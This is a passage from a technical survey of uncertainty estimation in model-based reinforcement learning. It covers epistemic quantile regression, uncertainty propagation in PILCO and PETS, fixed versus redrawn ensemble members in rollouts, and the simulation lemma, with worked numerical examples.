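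Here $\mathbf{v}$ lists the values of all states, $\mathbf{r}$ lists the rewards, $P$ is the transition matrix under the policy, and $\#$ denotes the pushforward. Applying the right-hand side means drawing next-state values from $\mu^\pi$, drawing a transition matrix separately from the posterior, and doing one ordinary Bellman update. If $\mu^\pi$ is the value distribution, the updated value of each state has the same distribution as before.

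Distributional reinforcement learning uses a similar-looking equation for the return $Z$:

$$Z(s) \overset{D}{=} r(s) + \gamma Z(S'), \qquad S' \sim P(\cdot \mid s)$$

The symbol $\overset{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. This equation draws a single next state, while the value equation averages over all of them. Suppose a state leads with known, equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with no randomness after that, no immediate reward and no discounting. The return is then 0 or 10, but the value is known to be 5. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) points out that the variance that distributional methods learn converges on the aleatoric part.

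Luis and colleagues also write their equation one state at a time, mixing the next states' distributions in proportion to the transition probabilities. Taken literally, this version is wrong because it gives the return distribution under the posterior-mean model. The correct calculation averages the next states' values within each posterior draw, as the matrix version does.

Repeating the update converges because discounting shrinks any difference between two starting guesses. Luis and colleagues measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which for two distributions of a single number is the average gap between matching quantiles. Suppose the distance between two guesses is at most $d$ in every state. If both are updated with the same sampled transition matrix, the rewards cancel, averaging over next states cannot increase the largest distance, and discounting multiplies it by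 $\gamma$. After $k$ rounds the distance is at most $\gamma^k d$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound falls to 1% of $d$ after about 460 rounds. The update can therefore leave only one distribution unchanged, and under the assumptions it is the value distribution.

When the assumptions fail, the update can still converge, but to the wrong answer. For the unrepaired machine, which returns to the same state at every step, the limit has a mean of 14.4 and a standard deviation of 1.6, the same standard deviation that the exact variance recursion gave. The limit has a single hump around 14 instead of two peaks, with almost no probability near either of the machine's possible values.

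### Epistemic Quantile-Regression

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so Luis and colleagues approximate it with $m$ numbers per state, $q_1(s), \dots, q_m(s)$. These are estimates of evenly spaced quantiles, with levels $\tau_i = (2i-1)/2m$. Ten numbers, for example, cover the levels 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Their algorithm, Epistemic Quantile-Regression (EQR), starts from arbitrary numbers and repeats three steps:

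1. Draw a complete model $\tilde{P}$ from the posterior.
2. For each state, form $m$ targets from the current quantiles of the next states: $t_j(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde{P}(s' \mid s)\, q_j(s')$.
3. Move each quantile $q_i(s)$ by $\alpha\left(\tau_i - \text{the share of targets below } q_i(s)\right)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.

(The published update puts the division by $m$ in the wrong place. The version here follows from the paper's own derivation.)

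At the 5% level, the third step moves the current estimate down by $0.95\alpha$ for each target below it and up by $0.05\alpha$ for each target above it. These movements balance when 5% of the targets fall below the estimate, which is then the 5% quantile.

Suppose the machine's four quantiles are 10, 12, 16 and 20. If the algorithm draws the sturdy make, the targets are 10.7, 12.6, 16.5 and 20.4, and every quantile moves up by $0.125\alpha$. If it draws the weak make, the targets are 9.9, 11.7, 15.3 and 18.8, and every quantile moves down by the same amount. The targets stay close to the current quantiles because the drawn make affects only one step. The stored quantiles, to which both makes have contributed, cover the rest of the machine's life.

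Building targets from current estimates is called bootstrapping (unrelated to the resampled datasets used to train ensembles). Luis and colleagues acknowledge that it biases the samples. Solving each sampled model completely would remove the bias, but would require the computation that EQR is meant to avoid.

A second source of bias arises even when no state is revisited. Each target uses the same quantile number $j$ for all next states, as if their values were always high together or low together. If two equally likely next states are each independently worth 0 or 10, the standard deviation of their average is 3.5, but EQR's pairing makes it 5. Storing quantiles for each state separately loses the information needed to pair them correctly.

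### Accuracy on small problems

Luis and colleagues first tested EQR with ten quantiles on a toy problem with one uncertain transition probability. They chose three posteriors for that probability, which produced bell-shaped, two-peaked and heavy-tailed value distributions. A parameter $\beta$ controlled how far the problem departed from the assumptions. At $\beta = 0$ the assumptions held, and the error in every quantile stayed around zero for all three distributions. As $\beta$ rose to 1, the covariance between the transition probability and the value increased, and so did the error after 10,000 steps, though they describe it as still relatively small.

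Sampling whole models is the better method for a problem of this size. EQR drew a new model at each of its 10,000 steps, and solving each one would have given 10,000 unbiased draws of the value.

The second test used a grid of three connected rooms, each five cells by five. EQR evaluated the optimal policy, estimating 100 quantiles of its value at the start. The distribution was wide with one episode of data and narrow with 100. EQR's estimates were close to the true distribution in both cases, but some error remained however long the algorithm ran, because the agent can revisit cells. The bias was typically close to zero near the median and largest at the extremes.

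EQR is least accurate in the lower tail, which determines the 1% quantile and the average of the worst 5% of values. For the machine, the recursion's limit has a 5% quantile near 12, although the machine has a 50% chance of being worth only 9.2. A fixed safety margin would not reliably correct such errors, because repeated visits can make the distribution too narrow and the pairing of next states can make it too wide. When the model is small enough, it is safer to solve sampled models and estimate the tail from their values. About 2,000 sampled models would give 20 values below the 1% quantile.

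### Results on control tasks

For simulated robots, Luis and colleagues combined EQR with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm that trains a policy network alongside a critic. In EQR-SAC, an ensemble of five dynamics networks approximates the posterior, and the critic outputs 51 quantiles. The policy maximises either the mean of the quantiles or, in the optimistic version, the mean plus one standard deviation.

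They compared it with several algorithms on 16 tasks, with ten random seeds each. MBPO trains SAC on short rollouts from a learned model, and QR-MBPO gives MBPO a critic that learns return distributions. The version of QU-SAC in this comparison maximised the average of its critics and did not use their variance. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, with a maximum of 1.

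| Method | 100 episodes | 250 episodes | 95% interval at 250 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQR-SAC, optimistic | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.69–0.81 |
| EQR-SAC, mean | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.65–0.81 |
| QR-MBPO, mean | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.56–0.73 |
| SAC | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.52–0.66 |
| QU-SAC | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.43–0.58 |
| MBPO | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24–0.42 |

The optimistic version scored about 17% higher than QR-MBPO, though their intervals overlap. The advantage varied a lot between tasks. On a task with a running cheetah, EQR-SAC with the mean objective scored 854 out of 1,000, compared with 679 for QR-MBPO. On a task where a robot finger has to spin an object, the same version of EQR-SAC averaged 567, while plain SAC reached 828 without a model.

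EQR-SAC differs from QR-MBPO in three ways: it stores five times as much simulated data, follows one ensemble member throughout each rollout, and trains its critic with a different loss. Luis and colleagues tested each change separately in QR-MBPO on a selection of tasks. With the new loss, QR-MBPO performed almost as well as EQR-SAC, while the other two changes made little difference. The loss averages each target over many simulated next states and actions, 25 by default, which removes much of the aleatoric noise. With only one sample, the optimistic version did worse on every task in that experiment.

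The policy that maximised the mean ignored the spread of the quantiles and still scored 0.73, so less noisy targets could explain much of the improvement, whether or not the quantiles describe epistemic uncertainty correctly. The ensemble had only five members, too few for the lowest of the 51 quantiles, at a level of about 1%, to be a reliable estimate of a one-in-a-hundred risk.

Uncertainty mattered more in Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, receives a small penalty for every action and gets a large reward only near the top. The optimistic versions of EQR-SAC and QR-MBPO did best, and maximising the mean made both much worse. In one run, EQR-SAC's uncertainty stayed high in one corner of the state space even as training continued. Luis and colleagues suspect this happened because each dynamics network smoothed the sudden jump in reward differently. In other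 tasks, the best degree of optimism varied. When the policy maximised a single quantile, the 90% level did best in the finger-spinning task and worst in a target-reaching task, while the median did the opposite.

### Keeping the model and its values together

Dearden and colleagues sketched a similar recursion, called local sampling, in 1999. It keeps a set of possible values for each state and action. To produce a new value, it draws transition probabilities from the posterior, draws a value for each next state from that state's set, and applies the Bellman equation for the best policy. Dearden and colleagues recognised that the values of different states are correlated, but drew them independently and hoped that discounting would weaken the dependence. They left testing the method to later work.

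Independent draws can understate the uncertainty, which is the opposite of the error caused by EQR's pairing. Suppose two next states are equally likely, and their values are either both 0 or both 10, with equal probability. The true standard deviation of their average is 5, but local sampling gives about 3.5.

Jorge and colleagues rejected the assumption that the model and the next value are independent. They warned that it amounts to treating the posterior-mean model as true and eventually eliminates the uncertainty about which environment a value belongs to. This warning is too strong in general, since the assumption is harmless when no trajectory revisits a state and beliefs about different states are independent, but it is nearly right for the machine.

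Their alternative, inferential induction, works backwards from the planning horizon. If $V_i$ is the value function with $i$ steps already taken, then

$$p(V_i \mid V_{i+1}, D) = \int p(V_i \mid V_{i+1}, P)\; p(P \mid V_{i+1}, D)\, dP$$

The last factor is the posterior given both the data and the next value function. If a running machine will be worth 33.6 at the next step, it must be sturdy, so the Bellman update should use $p = 0.98$, which gives 33.6 again. Likewise, a next value of 9.2 gives 9.2 again, so the distribution keeps both peaks.

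The practical algorithm, Bayesian Backwards Induction, only approximates this factor. It samples value functions for the next step, pairs each with every sampled model, and gives a pair more weight when the model's simulated returns are close to the sampled value. But a return can be close to 9.2 by chance, so even with unlimited rollouts and a narrow definition of "close", the algorithm would give the sturdy make about 30% of the weight for a value of 9.2. It also usually fits a normal distribution at each step, which would merge the two peaks even if the weights were right. Histograms would keep the peaks separate but are unwieldy with many states.

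In experiments on small discrete problems, including a maze with 264 states, the algorithm earned about as much reward as an agent that followed the best policy for a single sampled model. Jorge and colleagues call these results preliminary. The experiments compared rewards and did not test how accurate the value distributions were.

### Value distributions without a dynamics model

Model-free methods put a distribution directly on values or on the parameters of a value network. Bayesian Q-learning (1998), an early example, assumes that the return from each state and action is normally distributed and maintains a belief about its mean and precision. Antonov and Dayan (2024), in *Exploring Uncertainty in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the normal distribution with probabilities on a fixed set of possible returns and put a Dirichlet belief on those probabilities. Their agent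 learned a return distribution with two peaks, which Bayesian Q-learning could not represent, but it still used a normal distribution for its uncertainty about the mean return.

The more faithful representation did not guarantee better exploration. In 40 simulations, the new agent followed the best route on 84% of trials, and Bayesian Q-learning did so on 74%. A non-Bayesian agent with the same set of possible returns reached 93%, although it consistently overestimated how much it could gain from exploring.

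Bootstrapping causes a more basic difficulty. Schmitt and colleagues point out that a target made of $k$ observed rewards plus an estimated value captures only the uncertainty of the first $k$ steps. They put a normal distribution on all the parameters of a value network and replace the estimated value in the target with a simulated return, so that the target also varies with what happens later.

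*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) goes further and argues that bootstrapped methods do not infer a posterior over values. These methods use $r + \gamma \hat{Q}(s', a')$, where $\hat{Q}$ is the current estimate of the value of taking an action in a state. This quantity is a noisy observation of the Bellman operator applied to $\hat{Q}$, the result of one update of the current estimate, but the methods treat it as a noisy observation of the true value.

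Suppose the machine is of the weak make and the current estimate of its value is 20. The targets average $1 + 0.99 \times 0.90 \times 20 = 18.8$. With enough data, a posterior fitted to these targets concentrates around 18.8, the result of one update, while the machine is worth 9.2. Further updates will bring the estimate toward 9.2, but the spread of the posterior along the way does not measure the agent's uncertainty about the machine's value.

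Fellows and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true Bellman operator, or the closest one the network can represent, as the amount of data grows without limit. An estimate consistent with that operator then agrees with the ordinary non-Bayesian solution. This result applies in the limit of unlimited data, but an agent needs its uncertainty most when data are scarce.

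Bayesian methods without a dynamics model remain possible despite this objection. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) proves that a model-free agent can be Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected return averaged over the environments its prior allows. The proof requires a value function that depends on the whole history of observations, solves the right Bellman equation exactly and uses the assumed prior and likelihood.

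The assumed likelihood is often wrong in practice. *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Vaart, 2026) proves that several existing methods converge in a simplified setting, but statistical tests rejected the methods' standard likelihood assumptions on every benchmark tested. Priors based on data from unrelated tasks improved performance, so the choice of prior matters too.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) shows that the uncertainty of an ordinary ensemble of neural networks can collapse between clusters of data. Randomised prior functions are meant to prevent this, but they can disrupt value learning. The trainable network in effect learns from the altered reward $r + \gamma g(s', a') - g(s, a)$, where $g$ is the fixed random function, so $g$ adds noise to every target.

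Their algorithm, DEVOTE, separates the two signals. One network learns the mean value from the real rewards, another learns to cancel $g$ where there are data, and a third adds up the remainder along future trajectories. On a simulated cart and pole, this separation gave more accurate values and uncertainty that tracked the errors better. DEVOTE also explored more effectively than strong model-free and model-based competitors. For exploration, Diaz-Bone and colleagues got the best results by adding up the absolute sizes of the remainders, so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. The resulting sum measures how much unfamiliar territory the agent can reach, but it no longer estimates the value distribution.

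## Carrying model uncertainty forward through simulated trajectories

A robot has too many possible states to list, so planners usually estimate returns from rollouts. At the first step the state is known, and the dynamics model gives a distribution for the next one. From the second step on, the input state is uncertain too, and the planner has to combine this uncertainty with uncertainty about the dynamics. Several methods do this, and they can give spreads that differ by a factor of ten even with the same dynamics model.

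### Update rules

Take an ensemble of $B$ networks in which member $b$ predicts the distribution $f_b(s,a)$ for the next state. Most methods simulate particles, copies of the starting state that then move separately. Let $s^p_t$ be the state of particle $p$ at step $t$, and let $s^{p,b}_{t+1} \sim f_b(s^p_t, a_t)$ be the next state that member $b$ would give it. Chua and colleagues compared five rules:

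- Mean propagation moves a single particle to the average prediction, $s_{t+1} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \mathbb{E}[f_b(s_t,a_t)]$, and ignores the uncertainty.
- Moment matching pools the next states over all particles and members, then draws new particles from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance: $s^p_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_{p,b}[s^{p,b}_{t+1}], \operatorname{Var}_{p,b}[s^{p,b}_{t+1}]\right)$.
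- Distribution sampling pools over the members only, so each particle has its own normal distribution: $s^p_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_{b}[s^{p,b}_{t+1}], \operatorname{Var}_{b}[s^{p,b}_{t+1}]\right)$.
- Redrawn-member particles, called TS1 (TS for "trajectory sampling"), each pick a member at random at every step: $s^p_{t+1} \sim f_{b(p,t)}(s^p_t, a_t)$.
- Fixed-member particles, called TS∞, each keep one member for the whole rollout: $s^p_{t+1} \sim f_{b(p)}(s^p_t, a_t)$.

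Suppose a boat drifts in a steady current. One ensemble member predicts that it moves 1 metre east at every step, the other predicts 1 metre west, and both predictions are deterministic. After 100 steps, the rules give the following positions.

| Rule | Position of the boat | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation | At the start | 0 m |
| Moment matching | Normal, centred on the start | 10 m |
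| Distribution sampling | Normal, centred on the start | 10 m |
| Redrawn members | Random walk, centred on the start | 10 m |
| Fixed members | 100 m east or 100 m west | 100 m |

If either member is right, the boat ends up 100 metres away, and only the fixed-member particles end up there. The three rules that give a spread of 10 metres effectively choose a new current at every step, so most of the movement cancels out.

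### Moment matching in PILCO

PILCO uses moment matching with a Gaussian process instead of an ensemble, and computes the averages exactly, without particles. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, give the full equations. Here is the case of a one-dimensional state, with the action left out. The Gaussian process predicts the change $\Delta$ in the state, and the current state is normal with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$. With the kernel $k$, posterior mean $m$ and posterior variance $v$ defined earlier, and observations $y_i$ at inputs $x_i$, the expected change is

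$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \sum_i \beta_i q_i, \qquad \beta = (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$q_i = \frac{\alpha^2}{\sqrt{1 + \Sigma_t/\ell^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x_i - \mu_t)^2}{2(\ell^2 + \Sigma_t)}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the kernel value between observation $i$ and the current state, averaged over where that state might be. The law of total variance gives the variance of the change:

$$\operatorname{Var}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}[v(s_t)] + \operatorname{Var}[m(s_t)] + \sigma^2$$

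The three terms come from uncertainty about the dynamics, uncertainty about the current state, and noise. The next state then has

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \mathbb{E}[\Delta], \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t + \operatorname{Var}[\Delta] + 2\operatorname{Cov}[s_t, \Delta]$$

PILCO treats this state as normal too, although its exact distribution usually isn't, and repeats the calculation.

For the trolley on the uneven track, with a length scale of 1 metre and a single observation, the predicted gain in speed at the observed point was 0.79 ± 0.10 metres per second. If the trolley's position is uncertain around that point, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the same formulas give 0.56 ± 0.69 metres per second, excluding noise. About 90% of this variance comes from uncertainty about the track at the places where the trolley might be.

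An approximation that needs less computation replaces the function $m$ with its tangent at $\mu_t$. At the observed point the tangent is flat, so this method gives 0.79 ± 0.10, the same result as if the position were known. Deisenroth and colleagues found linearisation 5 to 10 times faster than moment matching but less reliable. In a simulated task where a moving cart has to swing a pendulum upright, PILCO succeeded in about 95% of tests with moment matching and 83% with linearisation. They attribute the difference largely to linearisation producing variances that were too small.

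The normal approximation lets PILCO differentiate the expected cost with respect to the policy's parameters and improve thousands of them at once. According to *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016), moment matching also gives smoother gradients and fewer local optima than particles do. On a real cart and pendulum, PILCO needed only 17.5 seconds of experience.

The approximation is poor when the trajectories split into separate groups, as they did early in learning on a double pendulum. PILCO then found a controller that brought the trajectories back together, perhaps because a wide distribution around the target raises the expected cost.

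A later version, Deep PILCO, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that uses dropout, which switches off a random set of units for each prediction. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes how Deep PILCO does moment matching. The method draws states from the current normal distribution, passes each through the network several times with different random sets of units switched off, and fits a new normal distribution to all the outputs.

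PILCO averages over the possible dynamics separately at each step. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that this treats model uncertainty as noise and ignores its correlation over time, which can make the predicted uncertainty too small. They add that moment matching is typically conservative, meaning that it tends to overestimate uncertainty. The two errors may partly cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

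### Keeping one model or redrawing it

All particles that keep member $b$ follow trajectories in a single environment with transition probabilities $P_b$, so their average return converges to the policy's value there, $V^{\pi,P_b}(s)$. If the members are draws from the posterior over models, the group averages are draws from the value distribution. For the unrepaired machine, the weak-make group averages 9.2 and the sturdy-make group averages 33.6.

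When a particle redraws its member at every step, its probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_b P_b(s' \mid s, a) = \hat{P}(s' \mid s, a)$$

regardless of which members it used before. Redrawing the member at every step therefore simulates the posterior-mean model exactly. The machine's particles average 14.4, the value at $p = 0.94$, however many of them there are.

The particles' returns still vary, with a variance of 146, but all of this is aleatoric variance in the posterior-mean model. Its closeness to the machine's epistemic variance of 149 is a coincidence. The correct predictive variance is 454, so redrawing also makes the forecast for a single machine much too narrow. Sorting the particles afterwards cannot recover the epistemic part, because they all have the same distribution.

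Redrawing gives the right distribution of returns under the two assumptions behind the uncertainty Bellman equation, but an ensemble of networks usually violates the independence assumption.

Frauenknecht and colleagues nevertheless describe redrawing as the typical way to simulate trajectories with an ensemble. They report that it overstates the randomness of the environment, and their method, Infoprop, is designed to remove this added noise. By contrast, Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, criticise redrawing for understating the uncertainty.

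The boat example shows how both can be right. The real boat would end up in the same place every time it was released, so the environment has no randomness. Someone who doesn't know the direction of the current should be uncertain by 100 metres about where the boat ends up. Redrawing gives 10 metres, which overstates the randomness and understates the uncertainty.

Hewing and colleagues demonstrate the problem with systems such as

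$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + w_k$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown constant and $w_k$ is noise. If $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 1, its effect on $x$ eventually has a standard deviation of $1/0.05 = 20$. Drawing a new $\theta$ at every step reduces this to $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 3.2$.

With a Gaussian process, keeping one model throughout a rollout means following a single function drawn from the posterior. The function can't be stored at every point, but a rollout needs its values only along the trajectory. Hewing and colleagues sample the first next state, add this simulated transition to the data, update the Gaussian process, and then sample the following state. This keeps the dynamics consistent if the trajectory returns to a place it has already visited, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. A faster method writes the function as a weighted sum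 of fixed basis functions and draws the weights once per rollout, so computation grows only in proportion to the rollout's length. In their simple examples, ten basis functions were enough to give almost the same results as the exact method.

Recent work on control studies whole-function sampling. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) warns that the number of samples needed becomes a problem over long horizons. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) derives a bound on how many sampled functions are enough for the simulated trajectories to define a region that contains the real trajectory with high probability. While running, its controller discards sampled functions that new observations have ruled out.

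Researchers still disagree about which approach to use. *SJEPA* (2026) draws one coherent model for each rollout, on the grounds that redrawing would make the model vary artificially over time. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* focuses on the objective in which the model is redrawn during the rollout, and treats a model fixed for each episode as a special case. Its algorithm, PSPO, averages the models' predictions in every Bellman update, so for a given set of weights it evaluates the policy in the weighted-average model.

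### Separating the variances

With fixed members, the particles come in groups, and the law of total variance applies directly. Suppose each of the $B$ members moves $m$ particles. Let $\bar{G}_b$ be the average return in group $b$ and $S_b^2$ the sample variance of the returns within it. The estimates are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b S_b^2, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \operatorname{Var}_b\left(\bar{G}_b\right) - \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_b S_b^2$$

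The subtraction corrects for the inflation that a finite number of rollouts causes. Chua and colleagues describe the same split for the state at a given step, without the correction. With 20 particles shared among five members, each member gets four, and the machine's uncorrected epistemic variance would be 51% too high on average. The corrected estimate is right on average, but with so few members it is very noisy and sometimes negative.

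To learn about the value, the planner has to group the returns rather than the states, because uncertainty about the states may not affect the return. For example, uncertainty about the boat's position has no effect if the reward depends only on how much fuel the boat burns.

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty even though their particles switch members. They measure aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the noise variances that the networks predict along the particles' paths. For the epistemic part, they also simulate a path of average predictions, $\bar{x}_t$, and at each step compute how much the members' outputs for that state differ:

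$$\operatorname{Var}_b\left[\mu_b(\bar{x}_t, a_t)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_b\left[\Sigma_b(\bar{x}_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\mu_b$ and $\Sigma_b$ are the mean and variance that member $b$ predicts. This is a reasonable sign that the plan enters unfamiliar territory, but it measures disagreement about a single step. For the boat it gives a standard deviation of 1 metre at step 1 and still 1 metre at step 100, when the two members' own paths are 200 metres apart.

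Huang and colleagues try to filter out aleatoric uncertainty during the rollout because they find that it makes the predicted variance grow too fast. This can help a controller in a noisy environment, but it can also bias the expected return. For example, a robot driving along the edge of a drop may be safe on its average path but fall on one run in ten.

### How PETS plans

Chua and colleagues called their algorithm PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". It learns no explicit policy. Instead it uses model-predictive control, in which the agent plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again. At each step, PETS does the following:

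1. Observe the current state and draw several hundred candidate action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. For each candidate, start 20 particles at the current state and move them forward with the ensemble to the planning horizon $T$.
3. Score the candidate by its average total reward, $\frac{1}{20}\sum_p \sum_\tau r(s^p_\tau, a_\tau)$.
4. Refit the normal distribution to the best candidates, draw new ones from it, and repeat for a few rounds. This is the cross-entropy method.
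5. Carry out the first action of the resulting sequence and record what happens.

After each trial, PETS retrains the ensemble on all the data. In a test on a running robot that used the real simulator instead of the learned model, five rounds of the cross-entropy method with 500 candidates each did much better than 2,500 candidates drawn at random.

Step 3 averages over the particles of every member, so the planner discards the simulated spread between members. Two plans with the same average get the same score, even if one does equally well in every member's environment and the other fails in two of the five. Vlastelica and colleagues make this objection, and their planner adds a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty, a bonus for epistemic uncertainty and a penalty for plans that are too likely to break a safety constraint.

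Even with fixed members, the group averages in PETS only approximate the values of its policy. Each candidate is a fixed sequence of actions, but the real agent replans after observing each new state. The particles also stop at the horizon. Estimating the value distribution of the replanning agent would require replanning inside every rollout, which would take far more computation.

### What the control scores show

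In 2018 Chua and colleagues tested PETS, with five members and 20 particles, on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, reaching with a seven-jointed arm, pushing with the same kind of arm, and running with a two-legged "half-cheetah". PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, and on the half-cheetah it used 1/125 as much data.

They then varied the model and the propagation rule separately, and found that the choice of model mattered more. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the cart and pole. The more elaborate propagation rules brought only small improvements. Moment matching was competitive on the cart and pole but unreliable on the half-cheetah.

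These results do not show that the rules give similar uncertainties, because the rules can give nearly the same average over a short horizon even when their long-run averages differ widely. Over the machine's first ten steps, the expected discounted reward is 7.5 with fixed members and 7.4 with redrawn ones, but over its whole life the figures are 21.4 and 14.4. Replanning at every step also lets the agent correct many errors before they accumulate.

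The ranking of the models is another reason for caution. A single probabilistic network did better overall than an ensemble of deterministic networks, even though only the ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty. Part of an ensemble's advantage may also come from averaging out its members' errors, which does not require the spread of their predictions to be correct.

PILCO's most striking result has a similar limitation. When Deisenroth and colleagues removed the model uncertainty from its Gaussian process, its success rate on the cart and pendulum fell from 94.5% to zero. The early predictions were then essentially arbitrary and far from the target, so the gradients vanished and the policy could not improve. PILCO clearly needed some uncertainty, but a spread of the wrong size could also have prevented this failure, and PILCO's spread ignores correlation over time.

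Chua and colleagues noticed another benefit of particle methods, which does not depend on estimating the size of the uncertainty correctly. Particle methods tolerated planning horizons that were too long, whereas mean propagation did badly with them. As the particles separate, the average reward far ahead depends less on the chosen actions, so rewards that the model cannot predict have little effect on the plan.

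PSPO, a method from 2026, had the best score on 13 of 18 standard offline datasets even though its models consistently overestimated the real returns. It starts with ten dynamics models and reweights them during training. On three half-cheetah datasets, the weights became so uneven that the ensemble was equivalent to 1.3 to 2.0 models. Giving all ten models equal weight lowered the scores there by 4% to 9%, so PSPO did better with most of the disagreement between models removed. These higher scores are not evidence that the remaining uncertainty was right, because the weights depend on how well each model agrees with the current value estimates, and not directly on how well it predicted observed transitions.

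*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared dynamics models of different quality and found that their scores were statistically equivalent under each of four planners. When the horizon and the number of candidates were varied, the scores remained equivalent in 11 of 12 settings. In the other setting, the planner was so weak that all the models did poorly. Substantially different models can therefore produce similar planner scores. All the models were well calibrated, so the study does not directly test what happens when the uncertainty is wrong.

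Checking whether the spread is right requires comparing predicted trajectories with real ones. *HopCast* (2025) found trajectory sampling better calibrated on average than mean propagation or moment matching. But keeping the members separate does not ensure that they differ enough. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) simulated each member of several ensembles separately for 100 steps. Intervals of plus or minus one standard deviation should have contained the real outcome 68% of the time, but contained it only 46% to 60% of the time.

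## Error growth over long horizons and when to stop a rollout

The ensemble members whose intervals covered too few real outcomes after 100 steps may have predicted each single step well. Small one-step errors can still add up to a large error in the value, so many algorithms stop rollouts early. They then have to estimate the rest of the return another way.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's value when every one-step prediction is nearly right. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration. It measures one-step error by the total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn the predicted distribution of the next state into the true one. If this distance is at most $e$ for every state and action, and rewards are known and lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then

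$$\left|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V$ is the policy's value in the real environment and $\hat{V}$ its value in the model.

The proof starts from the two Bellman equations. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel when one equation is subtracted from the other:

$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}\left[P(s' \mid s) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s)\right]V(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat{P}(s' \mid s)\left[V(s') - \hat{V}(s')\right]$$

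The first sum is the effect of getting one step wrong. Values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a probability of $e$ changes the expected next value by at most $e\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum averages the value errors at the next states, so it cannot exceed the largest error in any state, $D$. Together these give

$$D \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D$$

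and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

For the unrepaired machine, reducing the running probability from 0.98 to 0.97 lowers the value from 33.6 to 25.2. The lemma's bound on this difference is 99, which is almost uninformative because the value must lie between 0 and 100 anyway.

In the matrix notation used earlier, the exact solution of the equation above is $V - \hat{V} = \gamma X(P - \hat{P})V$, where $X$ holds the expected discounted visits to each state under the model. For the machine, the difference is $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 33.6 \times 25.2 = 8.4$, the product of the discount, the one-step error, the expected discounted visits and the value lost if the machine stops. The lemma's bound is loose because it replaces both the visits and the value lost with their largest possible size, 100.

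Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found a second source of slack. The standard proof lets the model misplace a further 1% of the probability at every step, which comes to more than all of it after 100 steps. In fact, the real and simulated state distributions still have at least a fraction $(1-e)^t$ of their probability in common after $t$ steps. Only the rest can earn different rewards, so

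$$\left|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)\right| \le r_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}\right]$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 49.7. No better bound is possible from the same information, because a machine that never stops is worth 100 and one with $p = 0.99$ is worth 50.3, a difference of 49.7. An agent that picks the best policy in its model can lose up to twice the bound compared with the best policy in the real environment.

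The lemma therefore works poorly as an error bar, but it is more useful for showing where errors matter. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version, with an extra factor of two, that replaces the largest error anywhere with the average error over the states the policy visits in the model. Errors in states that the policy never visits in the model then don't affect the bound.

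Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that low average error on the training data does not rule out large errors in long rollouts. A model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to use repeatedly. They search for such policies by treating a measure of one-step error as a reward, much as an uncertainty Bellman equation treats local uncertainty. Collecting data where those policies go reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

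### Compounding error

The lemma assumes that $e$ is small everywhere, but a learned model is accurate only near its data. A rollout can drift away from the data through compounding error. Each prediction is the input for the next, so a small error moves the simulated state slightly away from the real system's state, and the next prediction starts from there. After enough steps, the rollout may reach states unlike any in the data.

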